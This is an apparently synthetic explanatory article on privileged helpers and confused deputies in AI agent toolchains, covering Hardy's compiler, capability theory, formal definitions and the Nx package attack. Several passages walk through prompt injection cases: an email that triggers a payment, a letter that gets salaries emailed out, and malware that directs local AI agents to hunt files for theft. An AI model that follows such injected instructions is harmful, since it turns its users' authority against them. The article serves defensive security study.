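# Privileged helper tools as confused deputies in AI agent toolchains

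## What a privileged helper is and how it becomes a confused deputy

A privileged helper is a program that acts on request and holds permissions the requester lacks. For decades, the Unix mechanisms setuid and sudo have let ordinary users run selected programs with an administrator's permissions, so that they can finish a task without holding those permissions permanently. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) contrasts these mechanisms with the much more limited controls in current AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through software tools. An agent with few permissions of its own may rely on a helper such as a package installer, a file converter, a build system or a server that offers tools. A helper becomes a confused deputy when it uses its own authority to serve a request the requester had no right to make. Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer,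 introduced the idea in 1988 with a story about a compiler.

### Hardy's compiler

Hardy describes the story in *The Confused Deputy* as nearly true, with inessential details changed. It took place about eleven years before the paper was published, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a Fortran compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was stored in a directory named SYSX, and it recorded statistics on which language features people used in a file in that directory, STAT. It could also write debugging information to a file whose name the customer typed.

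Customers had no permission to write in SYSX, so the compiler needed its own permission to update STAT. Hardy and his colleagues gave it a "home files license", which let a program write to files in the directory that contained it. SYSX also held BILL, the company's billing records. A customer learned that name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found the license and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

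Hardy looked for a line of code to blame and found none. The code that wrote debugging output to a file the customer chose was correct when its author wrote it. Refusing names in other directories would have removed a useful feature. The author could not have checked for the name SYSX, which did not exist yet, and such a check would also have blocked people with a legitimate reason to put output there. Checking only for BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have had to edit the compiler whenever a new one arrived. The code became wrong when the staff granted the license. To foresee this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then it was not clear what to do.

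On Hardy's account, the underlying problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. The customer's command gave it the customer's permissions, which were meant for the debugging output, and its license gave it permissions over SYSX, which were meant for the statistics. The compiler had no way to indicate which authority a particular write relied on. It supplied only a file name, and either authority was enough to permit the write. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro named this arrangement ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way, since a program opens a file by giving its name, without presenting a credential.

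Tymshare first fixed the problem by adding a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two sets of permissions to use for each write. Some applications soon needed more than two sets, and the fix did not work for other kinds of permission. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and permit its use.

If the compiler's license had let it write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX, the billing records would have survived, but a customer could still have named STAT as the destination and ruined the statistics, a case Hardy mentions in passing. Such a license would follow the principle of least privilege, under which every program runs with only the permissions its task requires. This limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it doesn't ensure that the deputy uses each permission only for the writes it was meant for.

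The story also shows the difference between permission and authority. A permission is a kind of access that a system grants directly, such as writing to one file. Authority is everything a person or program can cause, directly or through other programs. The customer had no permission to write to BILL but had the authority to destroy it.

### From the compiler to the agent

Hardy's chain had three links (a customer, a compiler and a file), while an agent system has at least five: the user, the model, the agent runtime, the helper and the resource.

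The user is a principal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence as the unit of accountability. For AI agents, the term covers any person, program or organisation on whose behalf an action happens. One action can have several principals, such as the employee who typed the request and the employer who runs the agent.

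The model reads and produces text, and holds no permissions. Some of its output consists of tool calls, each containing a tool's name and arguments. The agent runtime, which is ordinary software, runs the model in a loop, carries out the calls and feeds the results back. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls this software the harness. It typically has the permissions of the account that started it, plus any passwords and access tokens its operator supplied.

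The helper usually runs as a separate process, so the runtime reaches it through interprocess communication, such as a pipe between two programs on one machine, a local socket or a network request. The helper receives only a message, which specifies the requested action and may identify the program that sent it, but does not include the conversation that led to the request. The helper then contacts the resource (a file, a database, a payment account), and the software guarding the resource checks the helper's permissions because the helper is making the request.

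Many tool servers receive these messages over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. When it released the current version on 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host application coordinates the model and runs a separate client for each server, and the host has the job of enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent. Servers should not be able to read the whole conversation. That is sensible isolation, but it has a cost here: a server cannot look back through the conversation to find out whether an argument came from the user or from a web page. Each request does carry a client identity, but in the project's published example this is an application's name and version,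 which identifies no person. (The protocol's documents also use "capability" for a feature that a client or server supports, which has nothing to do with Hardy's sense of the word.)

The permissions along the chain depend on the kind of helper. The table shows a typical arrangement for four kinds in which the helper has more permissions than the requester.

| Helper | What the user and runtime hold | What the helper holds | What the request names |
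|---|---|---|---|
| Package installer run as administrator | Write access to a project folder; the right to ask for a package | Write access to system folders | A package and version |
| File converter on a shared server | The right to submit a document | Read access to whatever the server's account can read | A document, which may itself name other files |
| Build runner | The right to submit code or start a build | Deployment keys, internal network access, the right to start other jobs | A version of the code and its build instructions |
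| Tool server for an outside service | The right to call the tool | A stored token for the service | A tool and its arguments |

None of these programs is always privileged. A package installer that runs under the user's own account can do only what the user could do by hand. If the same installer runs as administrator, it can change the whole machine, and it gives that power to any install script, which is code that a package supplies for it to run.

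Converters show even more clearly how the risk depends on the setting. An HTML document can refer to other files to include, and Pandoc, a widely used converter, tries to fetch them. According to Pandoc's *A note on security*, converting untrusted HTML on a server can therefore reveal anything the server process can read. A person who converts their own document on their own laptop gains no new access this way, but if Pandoc runs behind a web form, strangers can use it to read files on the server. The laptop case is also risky if the document came from someone else and the converted copy goes back to them.

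Build runners, which compile and test code, often work in cloud environments that contain secrets. According to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), tools may inherit, simply by running in such an environment, credentials, the right to execute commands and trigger further workflows, access to internal services, and the ability to modify shared databases or configuration. This is the same kind of ambient authority the compiler had, but much more of it.

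Tool servers vary most in how privileged they are. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that obtain authorization once, store the result and reuse it for whichever agent calls next. Such a server is plainly privileged relative to a caller who never had access. By contrast, a server that a user starts locally runs with the same privileges as the client that launched it, according to MCP's *Security Best Practices*. It has no extra authority to misuse unless it stores its own token or runs outside a restricted environment that confines the agent. An operator can easily create the second arrangement by accident, by confining the agent and forgetting the programs it talks to.

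### The agent as deputy for what it reads

The agent itself is the first component that can become a confused deputy. In a prompt injection, the agent reads material such as an email or a web page, and the model treats text in it as an instruction. Whoever wrote the text may have no access to the user's accounts, but the agent does, so if the model follows the text, the agent uses the user's authority on the writer's behalf.

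David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this confusion is harder to remove than the older kind. In SQL injection, an attacker types something into a web form that a database then executes as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as an instruction. But a language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends using ordinary, deterministic software to limit what they can do, rather than relying on filters. On this view, designers can reduce the risk and the damage but should not expect to eliminate either.

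*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent responsible for finance, but drops the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can verify who called it, but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. This case differs from Hardy's in three ways: a probabilistic model makes the decision, the authority is spread across several people and programs, and the hostile request arrives inside a document, whereas Hardy's customer had to type a command.

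Not every instruction in a document is an attack, since a user may ask an agent to follow the steps in an email. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, point out that the same request to delete a file can be legitimate cleanup or sabotage, depending on who issued it and what task the agent is pursuing. They classify an instruction as an indirect prompt injection only if it comes from an unauthorized source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Similarly, *AIRGuard* (2026) lets documents, tool outputs, packages and scripts inform what an agent does, but requires permission for actions with side effects to come from the user's task, policy or explicit consent.

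### The helper as deputy for the agent

The second place is further along, where a program with authority serves a request from the agent. The problem can arise here without any hostile text. For example, an employee with no access to salary records might ask an office AI assistant for a colleague's pay. The model passes the question to a tool server, which uses its own token to query the salary database and returns the answer. Like the customer in Hardy's example, the employee has used a program's authority to do something they weren't permitted to do themselves.

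This relation already exists inside the agent, between the model and the runtime. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) treats the runtime and the tools as trusted parts of an application and the model as an untrusted parser of text. The runtime usually has a tool exposure list, which fixes the tools the model may call regardless of their arguments, and it may also check the arguments' types. Neither the list nor the type check determines whether a particular customer may have a particular refund paid into a particular account. That decision requires per-call authorization, which checks the actual values against rules the model cannot influence. Without this check, the model in effect supplies both the action and the permission for it, and the runtime becomes the confused deputy.

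A requester's identity tends to get lost when a helper passes the request on. MITRE's *CWE-441*, the entry for confused deputies in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, illustrates this with a hardware example. A microcontroller on a chip is not allowed to read certain protected registers, but it can request a copy through another component that moves blocks of data around memory. That component has access to the registers and sends the request under its own identity, so the copy succeeds. The fix is to forward the microcontroller's identity with the request, so that the existing access rule applies to the microcontroller.

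The two confusions can occur in sequence. A stranger's text may steer an agent, which may then steer a build runner, letting the stranger use deployment keys that even the agent's user does not hold. Fixing one confusion does not fix the other. An agent immune to prompt injection would still relay the employee's question about salaries. A tool server that verified the user's rights would still serve an agent misled by an email, because the user is entitled to send payments and the request carries only the user's name.

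### Telling a confused deputy from other failures

MITRE notes that the term "confused deputy" could apply to most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker, since the vulnerable program already had permission to run code or open files. The Model Context Protocol guidance uses the term more narrowly, for one specific case. A tool server connects many client programs to an outside service under a single identity, and a user's consent for one client ends up covering another that the user never approved. The fix is to require separate consent for each client.

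*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) offers a formal definition. Let U be a user, D a deputy, and (o, r) a privilege, meaning a right r over an object o. A confused deputy occurs when four conditions hold:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it.
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D exercises (o, r).

With BILL as the object and writing as the right, the compiler satisfies all four conditions. But it also satisfies them on every ordinary run, when nothing has gone wrong. The customer cannot write to STAT, but the compiler can, and the customer's request to compile something causes it to do so. A helper that never did anything beyond its requester's permissions would be pointless, so the definition needs a further condition about what the requester was entitled to obtain. MITRE comes close to such a condition by requiring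 that the intermediary did not intend to forward such a request for that requester.

A helper has therefore acted as a confused deputy if it used its own authority to fulfil a request and the requester had no right to the result. A requester can also lose that right over time. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives the example of a worker agent that keeps a live token after the user has cancelled the task, so a request that was proper before the cancellation may be improper afterwards.

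Three other failures are often called confused deputy problems. The first is a requester with too many permissions of its own. If an agent with full access to a database deletes the wrong table by mistake, it has used authority its operator gave it, without going through a helper. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less privileged one would have been enough. The right remedy for this is least privilege, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as permissions that fit the current task and change with it, rather than a broad grant at deployment.

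A thief who copies an access token uses the owner's authority without any right to it, but presents the token directly rather than through a deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore lists token theft and the confused deputy as separate threats. The distinction matters in practice because measures such as tying a token to the machine that received it can stop a thief but not a helper that presents its own valid token for the wrong person.

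A programming flaw that gives an attacker control of the helper is the hardest case to separate from a confused deputy, because both involve the helper's authority and a requester with no right to it. The difference is who chooses the operation. Hardy's compiler did something it offered to every customer, but did it to the wrong file. A helper with a memory error may end up running the attacker's own code, which can do anything the helper could. Such a flaw also has a faulty line that a programmer can correct, which the compiler lacked. Some cases fall in between. If a converter should read only from one folder, but a badly written check lets a request name a file outside it, the converter still only reads files, so it is a confused deputy, though one with an identifiable bug.

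Real incidents mix these failures. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes a case that combines theft with a confused deputy, in which an attacker steals the token that authenticates a client to a local proxy, and the proxy then starts programs with its own permissions at the attacker's request. In the invoice example, an over-broad grant made matters worse because a task that only involved reading ended with access to a credential that could make payments. It is best to ask the two questions of each action separately, which requires records that identify both the requester and the helper. Those records are not always available. If a tool server passes a client's token straight through to an outside service, which the protocol forbids, the service may log the request under the wrong party.

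## What theory proves about permissions and capabilities

Hardy and his colleagues had to repair their compiler before anyone had a theory of what had gone wrong. Their attempts raised most of the problems that later proofs address.

### Hardy's repairs and two older principles

The new system call worked against the attack on BILL, although checking file names did not. As Hardy describes it, the call let the compiler switch to the customer's authority alone before opening the debugging file, and the operating system would then refuse to open BILL.

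Hardy objected that the call did not generalize beyond two authorities or beyond files, and that it required changes in many parts of the operating system. The rules for opening a file were already becoming too complicated, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s when he last wrote them down. Each clause that permitted a new category of access created security holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke working ones.

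The solution Hardy adopted replaces file names with capabilities. The compiler holds a capability to STAT and uses it to write statistics. The customer supplies a second capability, to the file that should receive the debugging output. A customer who has no right to BILL holds no capability to it, and so cannot pass one to the compiler. The same is true of STAT, which Hardy insists any rival solution must also protect. He later built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle.

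Thirteen years before Hardy's paper, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, two of which apply directly to deputies. Complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It also requires designers to have a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, and to be suspicious of any design that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. Least privilege limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a permission.

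Tymshare's system did check the write to BILL, but it wrongly treated the compiler as the source of the request. It checked the compiler's permissions and ignored the customer who had chosen the file. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings" and did not present them as guarantees. A violation shows the designer where to look again.

### Are access lists and capabilities equivalent?

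Many computer scientists regarded Hardy's preferred repair as just another way to store the same permissions. Their argument starts from the access matrix, a table that Butler Lampson described in 1971. It has a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each resource, and each cell lists what that subject may do to that resource. An access list is a column stored with the resource, and a subject's capabilities are a row stored with the subject. Since both record the same cells, they seem to permit the same things.

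Miller and colleagues reply that the matrix is only a snapshot. It does not specify who may change its cells, so two systems that start with the same matrix can develop differently under different rules. The matrix also does not show how a program refers to a resource. An access list sits with the resource and points to subjects, so the program needs a separate way to name the resource, such as a file name. A capability points from the program to the resource, so it both names the resource and carries the permission to use it.

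They go on to define seven properties that distinguish the two kinds of system. Two of these matter most for deputies:

- **Property A, no designation without authority.** Naming a resource always conveys the permission to use it. No access-list system can have this property, because it keeps names and permissions apart.
- **Property D, no ambient authority.** A program must select the permission it is using.

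Property A implies Property D because, if a program can name a resource only by presenting a capability, naming the resource also selects the capability. Property D does not imply Property A. A program that must select a capability for each access may still be able to name resources it cannot access, just as someone who must choose a key from a ring can still point at a door they cannot open.

With Property D alone, a careful programmer can avoid the problem. The compiler can keep one key for the billing file, accept another from the customer for the debugging output, and use each only for its purpose. But a compiler that tries every key it holds until the file opens is as vulnerable as Hardy's. Miller and colleagues therefore treat the removal of ambient authority as necessary but not sufficient. They argue that with Property A, a common kind of confusion in which a malicious party designates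 a resource it has no right to use "simply cannot occur".

Two more properties concern least privilege. Property B lets programs create subjects as they run, and Property G lets them create resources. Without B, a system that assigns permissions to user accounts cannot give one run of a program fewer permissions than another run under the same account. The other three properties concern how permissions are transferred.

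The reply refutes the argument from the matrix, but several of the differences it lists are facts about the systems people have built. Miller and colleagues say that access-list systems lack Property B "in practice". Property A is the only one that access lists cannot provide in principle, so the formal question is what that property achieves.

### A definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks

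*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) examines that question using a very small programming language. Each piece of code runs in a region, and each region has a principal. Every memory location has an owner, and code may write to a location only if its region's principal ranks at or above that owner.

The same program can run under either access-control rules or capability rules. The access-control rules check each write as it happens. The capability rules act earlier, halting the program as soon as a region obtains a reference that it would not be entitled to write through. This gives the language Property A. Every program that runs under the capability rules also runs under the access-control rules, but some programs run only under access control. For example, code may store a reference to a location it cannot write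 to and never use it. Access control permits this because no forbidden write takes place, but the capability rules halt the program. The two systems are therefore not equivalent when capabilities have Property A. An earlier equivalence proof by Chander, Dean and Mitchell concerned capabilities without it.

Under both sets of rules, a region can change only the locations that its own rank allows it to write. This guarantee would not have protected BILL, because the compiler had permission to write there. A definition of a confused deputy therefore has to depend on who influenced the write.

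Rajani and colleagues do this by leaving a hole in the program, into which an adversary may put any code, to run with the adversary's rank. They fix the starting contents of memory and a set of locations that the adversary wants to change. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every run that finishes and every location *r* in the set, at least one of two conditions holds:

1. **No adversary control.** Any other adversary code that lets the program finish would leave the same final value in *r*.
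2. **Direct adversary write.** The adversary, running alone from the same starting memory, could have put that final value in *r*.

If the first condition holds, the adversary has not affected the location. If the second holds, the adversary had no need of a deputy.

A stripped-down version of the compiler shows how the definition works. The caller can write to two locations, S for the source code and O for a reference to the output file, and must fill in both before the compiler runs:

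```
caller:    { any code }
compiler:  { (location referred to by O) := compile(contents of S) }
```

Suppose BILL contains the number 500 and the caller has no permission to write to it. The caller puts a reference to BILL in O and a program *p* in S, and the run ends with compile(*p*) in BILL. If the caller's code supplies another program, *q*, but is otherwise unchanged, BILL ends up containing compile(*q*). The caller therefore controls the result, and the first condition fails. If the caller runs alone, it cannot write to BILL, which stays at 500, so the second condition fails too. Because both conditions fail, the program has a confused-deputy attack.

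The access-control rules allow this attack because the compiler ranks high enough to write to BILL. Under the capability rules, the program halts when the caller's code tries to create a write reference to BILL. The caller can place a reference in O only if it could have written through that reference itself, so the second condition holds for whatever the compiler overwrites. This confirms Hardy's reasoning about the debugging file.

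### What capabilities prevent and what they leave open

A small change to the program defeats the capability rules. Suppose the deputy always writes to the same protected location and copies the value from a location the caller controls. If the caller supplies 42, the protected location will contain 42, and if the caller supplies 41, it will contain 41. The caller could not have written either value directly, so both conditions fail. The capability rules don't prevent this because the caller never uses a forbidden reference. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, with a web server as the deputy.

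Rajani and colleagues give two further examples. In one, the deputy writes 41 or 42 depending on a yes-or-no value from the caller. In the other, memory already contains a reference to a protected location when the program starts, and the deputy writes a value from the caller to that location. In all these cases the deputy already has the reference it needs and the caller influences what it writes, which the paper calls implicit designation. Capabilities prevent attacks by explicit designation, where the caller supplies the reference. This is consistent with Miller and colleagues' carefully worded claim, but not with the broader belief that capabilities rule out all confused deputies.

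These examples may seem too ordinary to count as attacks, since a web server that stores a visitor's comment also puts the visitor's value somewhere the visitor cannot write. Rajani and colleagues address this objection by letting a programmer endorse a region of the program, declaring that it deliberately acts on another principal's behalf. The definition then applies only to stretches of the program without endorsed regions. In their example of a compiler that charges by the job, the customer may properly affect the bill by submitting a longer program, but should not be able to replace the bill with compiled code. Much depends on the endorsement, since nothing in the definition checks that the endorsed code calculates the right charge.

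Capabilities do prevent every attack, as defined, if neither the starting memory nor the code of any unendorsed region that outranks the adversary contains a reference to a protected location that the adversary wants to change. Rajani and colleagues call these restrictions "extremely strong" and consider the resulting language useless for almost all practical purposes. A deputy that meets them can write to the locations that need protecting only in code that someone has endorsed. Even Hardy's repaired compiler needs an endorsement. It holds its own capability to STAT, and the statistics depend on the customer's program, so a programmer would have to vouch for the code that records them.

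Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance instead. The system labels each value according to the least trusted location that the program read to compute it. Before the program writes to a protected location, the system checks the labels on the value and the reference, and halts the program if either shows influence from someone who isn't trusted enough. A simpler version tracks only values that the program reads and copies, while the full version also records when an untrusted value has decided which branch runs. The table shows how each mechanism handles the four attacks.

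| What the caller influences | Access control | Capabilities | Simple tracking | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference the deputy writes through | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| The value written to a fixed location | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| Which branch the deputy takes | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped |
| The value written through a reference already in memory | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |

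Full tracking prevents all confused-deputy attacks in the language, with no restrictions on the program apart from the exemption for endorsed code. It has more runtime overhead than simple tracking, and it stops some harmless programs. One such program contains no adversary but uses a less trusted location to choose which of two constants to write to a more trusted location.

The proof that full tracking prevents confused-deputy attacks relies on the older idea of information-flow integrity. Its standard form, non-interference, requires that nothing untrusted affect the final contents of any trusted location. Rajani and colleagues prove that non-interference implies freedom from confused-deputy attacks, but that the converse is false. For example, a program that copies an untrusted location into a trusted one, with no hole for adversary code, violates non-interference because changing the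 untrusted location beforehand changes the result. It has no confused-deputy attack, because the definition of such an attack fixes the starting memory and varies only the adversary's code, and this program has no place for any. Preventing confused deputies therefore requires a weaker property than non-interference, although the one mechanism shown to prevent them for every program in the language enforces non-interference.

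### A condition for language-model agents

The 2016 definition covers only writes. Any code in the language may read through any read reference it holds, so the definition does not apply to an agent that discloses a secret. Siu and colleagues offer a simpler condition that does. They write R for the permission relation, a set of pairs in which (*a*, *b*) means that *a* may access or influence *b*. An agent that accesses a resource for a user is a confused deputy when

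(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In their example, an employee asks an agent to show all staff salaries. The employee has no permission to access the personnel database, so the first pair is absent. The agent has access for administrative work, so the second pair is present. If the agent runs the query with its own access, it meets the condition. It should instead use the employee's permissions, which would make the query fail.

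The condition has two weaknesses. First, it can classify a program that is working as intended as a confused deputy. Suppose the company lets staff see average pay but not individual salaries. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this kind of arrangement in 1975, using a protected program that holds the whole file and releases only certain statistics. The condition classifies that program as a confused deputy because the program has access to the file and the employee does not. Second, R does not distinguish between operations. If a payroll clerk may read salaries but not change them, the pair (clerk, database) is in R, so the condition is not met when the agent raises someone's salary at the clerk's request. Designers could avoid both errors by dividing resources more finely, for instance by listing the average as a separate resource, but the result then depends on how well they draw the divisions.

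*Proof-of-Continuity* handles these cases better. Its privileges specify an operation as well as a resource, and it adds to its four-part definition a distinction between what requesters may do themselves and what they are entitled to cause. Customers of a payment service cannot move money between banks, but they are entitled to cause a payment. A compiler that updates its own statistics is acting for itself, not for the customer. A deputy is confused when the request determines the target and the requester was not entitled to cause the result. Applying this definition still requires someone to record who is entitled to cause what.

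#### When the user is entitled but the instruction came from a document

Suppose a personnel manager, who may read every salary, asks the agent to summarize a letter from a job applicant. The letter contains an instruction to email the salary table to the applicant, and the agent follows it. Both pairs are in R, so the condition for a confused deputy is not met. The condition compares the agent only with the user who started the task, not with the applicant.

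Siu and colleagues cover this case under their separate definition of indirect prompt injection, which depends on the source of the instruction and whether the action serves the user's task. Applying that definition requires knowing which inputs the agent treated as instructions, where those inputs came from and what the task was. Siu and colleagues assign these judgments to "oracle functions", idealized components that always answer correctly, and say that real systems can only approximate them. They also say that determining which input acted as an instruction is an open problem in interpretability.

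The paper also combines its requirements into one formula for a secure action, but the formula makes the check on instruction sources redundant. It requires every action to serve the user's task, and it requires that each instruction come from an authenticated source *or* that the action serve the task. Any action that meets the first requirement also meets the second. In one of the paper's examples, a cooking assistant is ordering ingredients, and a recipe page specifies which payment card to use. The paper counts this as a violation even though the purchase serves the task, because only the user should choose the card. The formula could reject the purchase only through its separate rule about where data may flow.

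*Proof-of-Continuity* instead starts each task with a selected part of the user's authority, and each later step may keep or lose permissions but never gain them. If Cᵢ is the set of permissions at step *i*, the rule is Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, so no step has a permission the task did not start with. The manager's request would carry only permission to summarize the letter, so the agent could not validly read the salary table, even though the manager could. The protection depends on the initial selection. If the manager had asked the agent to answer applicants' questions about pay, the task might well include permission both to read salary data and to send email, and those permissions would cover the instruction in the letter.

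The same paper proves that no system can have all three of the following:

- authorization that depends only on which permissions a program holds, whatever caused the action;
- programs that hold permissions of their own alongside those that come with a request;
- safety from confused deputies.

The reasoning is close to Hardy's. Suppose a helper has its own permission to write to a file, and a request from someone without that permission leads it to write there. A check that considers only the helper's permissions must either allow or refuse both this write and one the helper makes for its own purposes. Since real services need permissions of their own, the paper concludes that the check must consider what caused the action. A capability that arrives with a request provides this information for one step, but a longer chain needs something that carries the information from step to step.

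### What proofs cannot show about deployed systems

All of these theorems depend on premises about the system. Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, states them unusually clearly while extending *Proof-of-Continuity* to programs whose steps branch and rejoin. When two branches lead to the same action, the action may ordinarily use only the permissions that both branches carry. If one branch carries only permission α and the other only permission β, the action has neither, unless someone explicitly authorizes the combination. Gallo proves that this rule excludes confused deputies from any system in which:

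- the model of the system includes every protected effect;
- whenever a request causes such an effect, the model contains a path from one to the other;
- software checks every effect against the permissions that reached it;
- no step on the path adds authority.

Gallo treats the four attacks from 2016 as different paths through such a model, and full provenance tracking as one way to find the paths. Engineers and auditors have to determine whether a particular installation satisfies the theorem's premises. If a tool server has a second connection to the database that the model omits, the database remains exposed even though the theorem is true.

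Language models make the second premise especially hard to meet. The tracking that Rajani and colleagues describe follows assignments and branches in a program's code, but in a language model all the text so far can influence each new word. A cautious tracker would therefore give every tool call the label of the least trusted text in the conversation. Once the agent had read one web page, the tracker would block any action that needed a more trusted source. A more permissive tracker would allow useful work, but the proof would no longer apply to it. Endorsing selected actions is a possible compromise, but it again relies on someone's judgment about which actions are safe.

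*Proof-of-Continuity* allows a program to start a new chain of actions from its own authority, since otherwise a compiler could not keep statistics. But the paper does not specify when a program may do so. It leaves the software that enforces the rule to separate a helper's own work from actions the requester caused. A misled helper could therefore treat something the requester caused as its own housekeeping and pass every check.

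The proofs also take the permissions as given. If an administrator mistakenly gives all staff access to the personnel database, an agent that reads out salaries meets none of the definitions of a confused deputy. Saltzer and Schroeder described the general problem in 1975. Preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. They also warned that designers who concentrate on unbeatable mechanisms may come to trust the whole system more than it deserves.

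They also thought that a system's provisions for changing permissions mattered at least as much as its initial permissions. In Hardy's compiler, for example, the code for writing debugging output was correct until the staff granted the license. A safety proof from the week before would have contained no error, but after that it would no longer have applied to the machine customers were using.

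## Incident reports on package installers

Tymshare's compiler became dangerous when the staff gave old code a new permission, whereas a package installer brings in new code that can use existing permissions. Coding agents now install packages for their users, often without anyone reading the code. From August 2025 to October 2026, attackers repeatedly used package and extension installers against the people who relied on them.

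### What an install command does

Suppose a coding agent needs a library for resizing images. The model proposes a command asking npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, to install one. The agent runtime starts npm under its own account, which on a laptop is usually the developer's. npm then goes through four steps:

1. It looks up the name in a registry, a public catalogue of packages, and chooses a version. The package lists others that it depends on, which list others in turn, and npm resolves all of those names too. (If the model has made up a name that nobody has registered, a stranger can register it.)
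2. It downloads every package on the resulting list.
3. It unpacks them into the project's folder.
4. It runs any install scripts the packages contain. Until July 2026 it did this automatically.

Install scripts have ordinary uses, such as compiling a component for the machine's processor or downloading a browser for automated tests. But the operating system gives them the same access as any other program the account starts, regardless of what the package is for. A script can read the account's files, use the network, and read the account's environment variables, where developers and build systems often keep passwords and access tokens.

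Permission to install a package can amount to permission to run a stranger's code. An operator might let an agent install packages but not run arbitrary commands, believing the first permission to be much narrower. If install scripts run automatically, the package's author can run any command, and so can its dependencies' authors, who may number in the hundreds.

Many projects accept any version of a package within a range, and the installer takes the newest that fits, so a release can reach users minutes after it is published. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of each package with a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the team that runs the main registry for Python, warns that a list of version numbers is not a lock file. Without checksums, the installer cannot check whether it has received the same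 contents as before.

### Nx and the AI tools already on the machine

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with 4.6 million downloads a week. They had stolen the project's publishing token through a flaw in its release pipeline, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's own account. According to Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, the first malicious version appeared at 10:32 pm UTC and npm removed the affected versions at 2:44 am, a little over four hours later.

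The packages carried an install script that ran with the permissions of whoever installed them. It collected GitHub and npm tokens, keys for logging in to other machines, and cryptocurrency wallets, then used the victim's own GitHub account to create a public repository and upload the stolen data there. This happened to more than 1,000 accounts. The stolen tokens still worked after the packages were removed. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, attackers used them two days later to make victims' private repositories public. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports that at least 6,700 repositories were exposed.

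Some victims had not asked to install anything. According to Safety's timeline, Nx Console, the project's code editor extension, installed the malicious versions automatically.

The script also looked for three command-line AI agents: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. When it found one, it told the agent to search the disk and list files that might be worth stealing. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* treats this as a development of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on a machine instead of bringing their own. Code that arrived through the installer was giving instructions to the agent, the reverse of their usual relationship.

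Although the agent served a stranger who had no right to the list, it does not seem to have been a confused deputy under the definition that Rajani and colleagues proposed, because the attackers could have produced the same result without it. The agent and the script both ran under the victim's account, so the agent had no file access that the script lacked. After the agent listed the files, the script opened and copied them itself. The agent contributed a flexible way of searching that the attackers did not have to write themselves. The only access it may have added was to a model, through the victim's account with an AI company.

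The agent would have been a confused deputy if the install script had run in a restricted environment and the agent outside it. The script could then have used the same instruction to reach files it could not open itself. Confining the installer is therefore not enough if the code it installs can still call an unconfined agent. The agent has no obvious way to tell whether a request came from the user or from a process on the user's machine.

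Socket, a company that scans packages for malware, reports that within 24 hours Nx had moved all its packages to Trusted Publishers, a system in which a registry accepts short-lived credentials from a designated release pipeline instead of a stored token. The project also began requiring two-factor login and, later, a person's approval for every release. About five hours after discovering what Nx Console had done, the team released a version of Nx Console without automatic installation. The other changes made it harder to publish a false version of Nx but did not reduce what an install script could do once it reached a user's machine.

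### From Shai-Hulud to Miasma

The Nx attackers had to exploit the stolen tokens themselves. The Shai-Hulud worms, which spread through npm in September and November 2025, automated that step. When an infected package ran on a package maintainer's machine, it used the maintainer's credentials to publish infected versions of their other packages, which could then spread the worm to more maintainers.

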